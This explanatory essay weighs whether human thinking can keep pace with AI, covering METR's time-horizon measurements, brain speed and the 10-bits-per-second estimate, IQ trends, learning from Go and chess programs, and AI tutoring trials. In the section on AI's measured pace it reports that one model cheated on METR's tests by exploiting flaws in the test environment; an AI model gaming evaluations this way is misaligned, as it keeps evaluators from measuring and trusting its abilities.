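# Can human cognition keep pace with AI? Fixed capacity, co-evolution and mind uploading

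## What the three views claim and what keeping pace means

Cognitive capacity is how much and how well a mind can perceive, remember, learn, reason and decide in a given time. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic decades ago, but people still did most other kinds of thinking. AI systems now write software and carry out parts of scientific research, and new generations arrive within months of each other, while human brains do not change that quickly. Psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued since at least 1960 about whether people can keep up anyway, and how.

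Their answers fall roughly into three views. On the fixed-capacity view, human cognitive capacity will stay close to its present level while AI advances. On the co-evolution view, people and AI change each other, so human capacity rises along with machine capacity. On the uploading view, running human minds on computers is the only way, or the best way, for humans to keep up. No single author made this division, and several of the writers below hold parts of more than one view.

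### The three views

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, best known for arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, hold the bluntest version of the fixed-capacity view. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* with one word, "No." They think the brain can be improved, and they favour research on human enhancement, including brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it. Other people hope to enhance humans by selecting embryos by polygenic score, a prediction of a trait that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Yudkowsky and Soares object that enhancement is too slow, because it is in its infancy and its methods are far more constrained than those of AI. This version of the view is also the hardest to refute, because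 it requires proof only that humans improve more slowly than AI, not that human ability has a ceiling.

The co-evolution view is older. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later directed Pentagon funding for computer research, proposed a partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. He had recorded his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours calculating to put six sets of measurements into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but the mechanism is clear. If a machine took over the whole 85 per cent, the same brain could do between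 six and seven times as much real thinking in a day (1 divided by 0.15). Psychologists now call handing over mental work in this way cognitive offloading.

Licklider argued only that the partnership would be productive for a long interim. To avoid a quarrel with AI enthusiasts, he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the symbiosis, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

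Later writers have been bolder. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that people would merge with their machines. Ross Dawson, in *The most dangerous idea ever is that humans will be vastly transcended*, calls humans "very clearly not static" and bases much of his case on an argument by the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch argues that brains and computers are both universal, meaning that each can in principle carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. If people lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper did before. Deutsch treats the objection that people lack something else, which no machine could supply, as a claim that the world is not explicable, and he likens this to an appeal to the supernatural. If sound, his argument removes any limit on what people can eventually understand, but it does not establish how long understanding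 would take, and keeping pace with AI depends on that. Dawson acknowledges that people may need BCIs to keep up and that no solid evidence yet settles the outcome.

The uploading view starts from whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is accurate enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an engineering roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning one brain in detail and building the software from that scan. The scan would have to yield a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections, as well as a good deal of information about how each part responds to signals.

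Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of a system at time *t*, and let *f* be the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the inputs *I*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)). Another rule turns the state into outputs. A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its update rule is also *f*, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are very probably chaotic, so tiny differences would grow and no copy could track the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload is an emulation of a particular person that meets such a standard.

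An uploaded mind would be software, so it could run at a different speed from the original, and anyone who held the file could copy it. These two properties support the uploading view because such a mind would benefit from faster and cheaper computers much as AI does. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec presented the transfer of minds into machines as a way for people to share in a future that would otherwise belong only to machines. Sandberg and Bostrom are more cautious. They cite the economist Robin Hanson on the economic impact of copyable brains and say that emulation "may represent a radical new form of human enhancement", but their opening list of reasons for interest in emulation does not include keeping up with AI.

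### What "keeping pace" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "keeping pace," which can mean three things. It can mean matching AI's level of ability, so that people do the same work as well as it does. It can mean matching AI's rate of improvement, so that the gap, whatever its size, does not widen. Or it can mean staying able to understand and direct AI. The third standard is the loosest, and people often direct others whose skills they lack. A hospital director who cannot operate can still run a surgical department, provided that she can tell good results from bad ones and can stop a surgeon who gets bad ones.

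It also matters whose capacity is meant. Unaided capacity is what a person can do without a machine, aided capacity is what a person and a machine can do together, and collective capacity is what a laboratory, a profession or a whole society can do. Writers shift between these meanings. As evidence that human ability has no limit, Dawson cites the growth of knowledge over a few thousand years, from superstition to subatomic physics. That growth shows collective capacity, built on writing, instruments and schools, and it could have happened even if human brains hardly changed.

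So a view can be right in one sense and wrong in another. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that unaided people will match neither the level nor the rate of AI, and the question of direction would remain open. Their own view leaves some room on direction, because they think smarter humans might help humanity find a way out of the danger, even though they could never compete with a superintelligence. Licklider conceded level in the long run and based his case on direction in the meantime. Uploading, if it worked, might close the gap in rate for people who uploaded, but it would not directly help anyone else.

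### The measured pace of AI

The most cited measure of AI's pace is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human completion time. The system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

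METR (2026) re-estimated the figures in January with a larger set of tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend has steepened. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

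Those numbers are less certain than they look. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, using estimates for the rest. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often by exploiting flaws in the test environment that the result depended heavily on how the evaluators counted those attempts.

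The research institute Epoch AI instead merges scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR used Anthropic's version of the index, which covers the company's own models, to study how far AI is speeding up research there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported in November 2026 that the scores have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 once they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so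 outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, mainly through human researchers who use it as an assistant. This complicates any picture of a race between humans and AI, since AI progress depends partly on how fast people work with AI. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff estimated that they were around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as without any AI, but the models improved about twice as fast as before. Either the staff overestimate their productivity or something other than their effort determines how fast the models improve, and probably both are true.

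Gains are also uneven across kinds of work. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published later in November and adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says some abilities continue to grow exponentially while judgment lags. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

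OpenAI's *Research acceleration* also estimates that the company's agents, working unaided, raised their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. Success was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users, and OpenAI describes people as still central to the work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such workplace data with benchmark trends and concludes that the trends badly overstate what AI can do in real research. The criticism has merit, because METR's measurements reached the limit of their reliable range, 16 hours, in May, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of real tasks lasting two to four hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap is too large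 to ignore. As of late 2026, then, people can't match AI's rate in well-specified technical work, but they still do much of the directing.

### Why task length is not intelligence

A time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. METR notes that it does not mean the AI system works for two hours. Systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with a two-hour horizon may still fail at some tasks that take a person two hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who already knows the project.

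The subject matter is also narrow, because the original tasks all came from software engineering or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Growth looked similar across domains, but the horizons differed in length, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A single number for how intelligent a system is would have to average over these domains, and there is no agreed way to weight them.

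A person has no time horizon in this sense, because the measure is based on how long tasks take people. Applying it to a person would only give her own working time. Other scales don't compare people with AI either, since an IQ score ranks a person against other people and the Epoch index ranks a model against other models.

Some tests do give people and AI the same tasks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on one of them, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments called ARC-AGI-3, and needed on average about half as many actions per level as human solvers. It scored 62.7 per cent with the neutral software wrapper that the test's organisers use for all developers. OpenAI's president suggested that people may look back on this model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people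 across nearly all cognitive work. The organisers replied that closed, rule-bound puzzles cannot establish that. Such comparisons hold for one task under one set of conditions, and they do not provide a common scale for measuring people and AI.

### Eightfold in a year

Growth figures are still useful if the reader knows what they leave out. A quantity that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) in a year. With a doubling time of four months that is 2³, or eightfold; after two years it is 64-fold, and after three years 512-fold. Four months is a round figure close to METR's estimate for models since 2023, and the answer is sensitive to the choice:

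| Doubling time | Models on which METR fitted it | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | 3.6-fold |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 6.9-fold |
| 4 months | (round figure) | 8-fold |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 17-fold |

A human quantity that stays constant, such as the number of words an adult reads in a minute, has a growth factor of 1 after one year and after three. On a chart, the AI curve rises above this flat line almost at once, which makes the fixed-capacity view feel obvious.

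The chart compares growth, though, so it doesn't show who is ahead. An eightfold increase on GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, for example, is still under half an hour. Task length in hours and words per minute are also different units, so the height of one line above the other has no meaning. The curve holds only if the doubling continues, and three years of data on well-specified tasks cannot guarantee that.

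The flat line describes a person working alone. Someone who uses the system gets part of its eightfold gain, and the size of that part depends on the work. If she can check a result much faster than she could have produced it, such as by running a test, she may be able to direct a system whose tasks grow eight times longer without reading any faster. But if she has to read everything the system wrote to check it, her reading speed limits how much they can do together.

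## The limits of the unaided human brain

The view that human ability is fixed rests on two kinds of measurement. Neuroscientists have timed parts of the brain, and psychologists have timed people doing tasks. Both find that humans are very slow compared with computers, although the speed of individual brain parts is a poor guide to how fast a person thinks.

### Slow parts in a small skull

A neuron signals by firing, which means sending a brief electrical pulse down a fibre to other neurons. It can fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the pulse travels at 1 to 100 metres a second. A 2026 paper in *Science China Information Sciences* bases its case on similar numbers. According to Rambler's *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые*, a Russian news report on the paper, it puts the firing limit at 100 to 200 times a second. It also states that the brain reached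 roughly its present size about 300,000 years ago and that its basic structure has barely changed since, whereas developers can redesign an AI model and release it worldwide within weeks.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, estimates that microprocessors run between a million and a billion times faster than neurons. An ordinary processor goes through about 3 billion cycles a second, which is 15 million times the rate of a neuron firing 200 times a second. But most neurons fire far less often. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give an average of a few firings a second in the mammalian cortex, which makes the processor about a billion times faster. Using his low figure of a million, Hendrycks calculates that a mind with that advantage would have the equivalent of 11 days for every second a person spends thinking.

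| Property | Human brain | Computer hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the basic part | up to a few hundred firings a second | about 3 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | 1 to 100 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Power | about 20 watts | 29.6 million watts for the supercomputer El Capitan |
| Size | what fits in a skull | whatever the owner can house and supply |
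| Making another | nine months, then about 20 years of upbringing | copying a file |

As Hendrycks says, the 11-day figure holds only if everything else is equal. It isn't, because a processor cycle and a neuron's firing do different amounts of work. The brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, so one firing reaches about a thousand connections on average, and vast numbers of neurons work at once. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) puts the brain's total at around 1 exaflop, or a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. El Capitan, the most powerful supercomputer in February 2026, reached 1.742 exaflops. The figure for the brain is a rough guess, but it suggests that billions of slow parts working together can roughly match the fastest machine. AI's measured speed advantage is also far below a factor of a million. METR found that when AI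 systems can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

The brain uses energy far more efficiently than today's computers. The supercomputer El Capitan draws about 1.5 million times as much power for less than twice the estimated computation. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) traces much of the waste to the separation of memory from processing in ordinary computers, because moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic does. The Stanford physicist Surya Ganguli (2026) expects neuroscience to help AI close a gap of "many orders of magnitude" with biological intelligence. The brain's efficiency doesn't help people keep pace with AI, though, because a company can buy more electricity to get more computation, but people can't think faster by taking in more energy. The brain already uses 20 per cent of the body's metabolic energy while making up about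 2 per cent of its mass, according to *More than MACs* (2025).

There is also little room to enlarge the brain. The cortex, its outer layer, already folds to fit the skull. Global Times' *Chinese scientists identify key gene linked to evolution of human intelligence* compares the unfolded area of a human cortex to three sheets of A4 paper, and that of a mouse to a postage stamp. A bigger brain would also need longer nerve fibres. A pulse travelling at 1 metre a second takes 150 milliseconds to cover 15 centimetres, which is already a noticeable delay, and would take twice as long to cover twice the distance. Size is also an unreliable guide to ability, since whales and dolphins have more elaborate folds than humans but are not cleverer.

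Brains cannot be copied, and this may matter more than their speed. Once an AI model has learned a skill, its developer can run thousands of copies with the same skill, whereas a retiring surgeon's successor has to start from medical school. Hendrycks notes that even a person's children share only half of her genome and take about two decades to become fully functioning adults.

### Four items at a time

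Working memory holds the information a person can keep in mind and use at one moment. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that it holds about seven items. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments in which people could not rehearse or group the items, and found that the number fell to about four.

An item here is a chunk, meaning anything the person has learned to treat as one unit. The digits 1-9-4-5-1-9-8-9 are two items to someone who recognises the years 1945 and 1989, and eight to someone who doesn't. Chunking explains how training can greatly increase the amount a person recalls without raising the limit. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised recalling digits for more than 230 hours and went from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and coded the digits as running times.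 When the experimenters switched to letters, he could recall about six.

People also think about one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister cite the psychological refractory period, the delay that appears whenever someone has to respond to two tasks at once. Even chess grandmasters, who would benefit greatly from following several lines of play in parallel, go through them one by one. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which searched 200 million moves a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by only one point over six games. Kasparov nearly kept level while examining moves one at a time because he knew which few were worth examining. Narrow working memory is a real constraint, but its effect depends heavily on what a person has learned to put in it.

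### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister try to express how fast a whole person processes information as a single number, in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They combined results from earlier studies rather than running new experiments, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

Typing shows the method. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, which is two words a second. At five characters a word, she makes ten keystrokes a second. If every key were equally likely, each keystroke would carry about 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character carries only about 1 bit. The rate is therefore

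2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists really do depend on that predictability, because they slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

Tasks that involve little movement give similar rates. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he takes in about 65 bits, or about 12 a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack in 12.74 seconds managed 18 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed 5 bits a second. The idea of a steady rate goes back to the psychologist William Hick. As *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* recounts, Hick found in 1952 that reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, so each extra bit adds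 the same amount of time.

The 6 million cone cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion. By Zheng and Meister's count, people act on about one bit in every hundred million they receive. Their estimates also suggest that storage space does not hold people back, because the brain's connections could store up to 50 terabytes, while someone who absorbed 10 bits a second, day and night for a century, would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

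Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He later published the objection with J. Andrew Pruszynski as *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025). But he accepted the argument for conscious tasks, which include writing software and running a laboratory. On unconscious learning, Zheng and Meister reply with the case of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to lines that covered 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180. Even if the kittens learned this perfectly, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

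Which movements count as information also depends on how the experimenter defines the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the measure as the uncertainty about the outcome that a person removes each second. Hitting a key slightly harder carries no information in typing, because the typed letter stays the same, but it would at a piano, where it would change the music.

Ten bits a second is also a loose average. Zheng and Meister's survey ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising digits to 39 for speech, up to 45 for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle puts the limit at under 50. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he heads a company that makes brain implants, but the survey supports his figure. A factor of five makes little difference to a gap of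 a hundred million, but it matters more when estimating how fast a person can supervise a machine, since supervision consists largely of reading.

More seriously, bits measure how much someone chooses, not how well. A poet and a typist who copies her poem produce the same number of bits, but the poet has a lower rate because she takes longer. A mathematician who spends a year finding out whether a conjecture is true produces one bit. By the typing calculation, a program that wrote 100 words a second would produce 500 bits a second, even if the words made no sense. The estimate is therefore good evidence that people take in and give out information slowly, but weak evidence about the value of the thinking they do in between.

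Researchers observe a limit of 10 bits a second in people, but nobody knows what causes it, and no one has derived it from physics. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* derives several known patterns of reaction time from a simple model of how much information neural firing rates can transmit. Zheng and Meister doubt that slow neurons are the cause, because a single cortical neuron can carry about 10 bits a second by itself. They suspect that people inherited thinking about one thing at a time from early animals, whose nervous systems only had to steer one body towards food.

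### Test scores that rose and fell

Average performance on intelligence tests has risen a lot, a trend called the Flynn effect, which should not have happened if unaided capacity were strictly fixed. Test makers reset the average IQ to 100 whenever they revise a test. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, showed that people who took both an old and a new version usually scored higher on the old one, so average performance must have risen between the two. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek, in *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found a rise of about 0.28 IQ points a year between 1909 and 2013.

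Taken literally, the trend implies that an average person in 1909 would have scored about 71 by the standards of 2013, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn thought this absurd and concluded that people had changed how they use their minds. He suggested that someone in 1900, when asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The correct answer on the test is that both are mammals. Modern schools and jobs train people to sort things into abstract categories, and the largest gains came on tests of abstract reasoning. This is a real change in what people can do without a machine, but it is far from an improvement in every mental ability.

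In some countries the rise has since reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, in *Flynn Effect and Its Reversal Are Both Environmentally Caused* (2018), studied the tests that young Norwegian men took for military service. Scores rose for men born from 1962 until the mid-1970s and then fell for those born up to 1991. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so a change in which families had more children cannot explain it. Something in the environment raised scores and then lowered them, and researchers still disagree about what it was.

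Schooling is the best-documented cause of higher scores. Its effect is hard to measure because children who score well tend to stay in school longer. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that dealt with this problem in different ways. Studies that adjusted for an earlier test score found that an extra year of education added about 1.2 IQ points. Studies of reforms that made pupils stay in school longer found a gain of about 2.1 points. Studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off for starting school found the largest effect, about 5.2 points.

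It is less clear what schooling improves. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) analysed Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a set of tests at about 70, and found that education had raised particular skills rather than the general ability that the tests share. Schooling is also hard to extend in countries that already educate people into their twenties, and even a gain of 5 IQ points per extra year of schooling would not keep up with AI, which improves every few months. Human cognitive capacity is not strictly fixed, but the recorded changes took decades and can reverse.

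### The collective brain

Much larger gains have come from people learning from each other. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue that inventions owe less to lone geniuses than to large networks of people who copy, combine and pass on ideas. A bigger or better-connected network produces more inventions even if its members are no cleverer, because people can combine more ideas and fewer ideas are lost when someone dies.

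Muthukrishna and colleagues tested part of this in 2014. Volunteers learned to reproduce a picture with image-editing software and passed on what they knew to the next group, through ten "generations". Some newcomers could learn from only one predecessor and others from five. Skill built up over the generations among those with five predecessors, but not among those with one. A laboratory task with 100 people is very different from the history of science, but it isolates the mechanism well because the volunteers differed only in how many predecessors they could learn from.

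Culture also changes what one person can do alone. Most people can't multiply 47 by 6 in one step, but a child who learns to add 40 × 6 to 7 × 6 can do it while holding only two or three numbers in mind, within the same four slots of working memory. The method took generations to develop, but a pupil can learn it in an afternoon. Professional Go players similarly improved by studying the moves of AI programs. Such learning alters connections in the brain, but it doesn't change the speed of the neurons or the size of the skull.

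Slow evolution does not imply that human capacity is fixed. The brain has changed little in 300,000 years, and natural selection will not change it quickly enough to matter (deliberate genetic selection is a separate question). But people with much the same brain made stone tools and later developed quantum mechanics, so human achievement cannot depend on the brain alone. Anyone who argues from biology that people will achieve no more in future than they do now has to explain why people today already achieve so much more than their ancestors did.

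The brain still limits how fast culture can work. Hendrycks argues that AI systems could form their own collective intelligences, in which each system maintains thousands or millions of relationships, while a person can maintain only about 100 to 200. People get round that limit by reading strangers' books, but they can read only one at a time. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009), found in patent records that inventors in the United States had become older at their first invention and more specialised, and were working in larger teams. As knowledge accumulates, each newcomer needs longer to reach the frontier and covers a smaller part of it.

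## How working with AI changes people's own skills

AI could help newcomers reach the frontier of their field sooner, and could also teach them things that no person has yet worked out. For the co-evolution view to hold, an AI system has to find something new, people have to study it, and they then have to perform better without the machine. This has to happen repeatedly, because if people improved only once, AI would pull ahead again with its next improvement.

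Many studies of AI at work don't test people without it, which is the most important step in finding out how their own skills have changed. A student who hands in a better essay with ChatGPT's help may understand the subject better or may have copied the text, and only a test without ChatGPT can show which. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that usage records show what people do with AI but not what they can do on their own afterwards. Controlled experiments measure that more directly, but only in narrow groups. Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is weakening skill formation across whole populations.

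### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Other superhuman programs followed in 2017, and professionals began to study them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after the program's own choice, and rated the decision higher the smaller the difference.

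By this measure, professional play hardly improved for 66 years, then improved substantially after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began departing from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. For each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that made its sequence differ from every earlier game in their records. Before AlphaGo, these new moves averaged 0.61 points worse on the quality index than familiar ones. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points.

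At least some of the players' improvement was in judgment, since memorising the programs' moves cannot alone explain good moves in positions a player has never seen. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 about 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from the program's line.

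Professional Go players normally compete without AI, so their match records, which cover about five years after AlphaGo, measure unaided skill. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) mentions reports of players cheating with AI in professional matches, particularly as play moved online during the pandemic, but the improvement began before that. The records cannot show how well players would keep their new skill if they stopped training with the programs, because the players never stopped.

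### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract chess knowledge directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. They treated a concept as a direction in the numbers that pass through AlphaZero's neural network, and searched for directions associated with a plan lasting several moves. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples.

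Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage test. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Converted from percentages into puzzles, the results were:

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
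|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to draw a black pawn forward, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's shelter, so White could sacrifice the queen four moves later and still have the better position. This grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson, and in two of four afterwards. The teaching did not always work. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards.

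All four grandmasters improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters worked without AI in the last stage, but the experiment ended there, so it is unclear how long they remembered the ideas. The study is still good evidence that people can learn some machine knowledge, but it is little help in estimating how much, since Schut and colleagues deliberately picked concepts that seemed teachable.

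### AI as a tutor

Most people who learn from AI learn things that other people already know. This could raise unaided capacity by getting more people to the frontier of human knowledge, or getting them there sooner, but it doesn't extend that knowledge.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Some pupils got help in mathematics from human tutors alone, and others from LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. When they moved on to a new topic, pupils who had worked with LearnLM solved 66.2 per cent of new problems, compared with 60.7 per cent for those who had only human tutors. Several tutors said they had picked up teaching methods from the model. The companies were testing their own product and did not measure longer-term effects.

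A larger set of trials compared an AI tutor called Medly with ordinary revision for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils sit at about 16. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that pupils averaged 13.95 marks with Medly and 11.39 without it, on a single test after the revision period. That gain of 0.33 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. But 929 pupils took the first test and only 644 took the last, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. If the pupils who left differed between the groups, the true gain could be larger or smaller.

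University students have shown gains too. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that a purpose-built AI tutor taught physics better than a class with active exercises did. They tested students soon after the lesson.

However, people mostly use ordinary chatbots, which will write an essay as readily as explain one. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, therefore gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Only half the rooms had ChatGPT. All the students then took a test without AI, and almost all returned about a week later to take another test and write another essay, again without AI.

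Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher a week later. The later gain is uncertain, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about 7 times in 100. Some of the first gain may be due to cheating, because more students in the AI group looked things up during the test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of that gain. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

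How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. According to chat logs, 61 per cent of users mainly asked it to explain things, while 9 per cent had it do the work. The second group handed in much better essays than students without AI, by 1.5 standard deviations, but this advantage had gone a week later, when they wrote alone. Students who had asked for explanations kept most of their gain on the tests. The second group contained fewer than ten people. They also chose how to use the tool, so they may have been less interested in the subject from the start.

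### Better practice, worse exams

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics solved 48 per cent more than students without it. In a closed-book exam without AI at the end of the same session, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had it. Another group used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of simply giving the answers. These students did even better in practice and scored about the same in the exam as students without AI. The loss therefore came from the first version letting students skip the work.

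Students took those exams within hours, as part of an experiment. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined whether a gain and loss like this, 48 per cent and 17 per cent, also appeared in ordinary study over several years. They used records from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require her to read and move a plot on the screen.

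In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. Among high-school students it fell by 31 per cent, and among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use chatbots, it didn't measurably change. The difference in time also disappeared when someone supervised the students. On supervised questions about material they had studied earlier, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A student who would have got 60 per cent right would get about 53 per cent right after a drop of that size.

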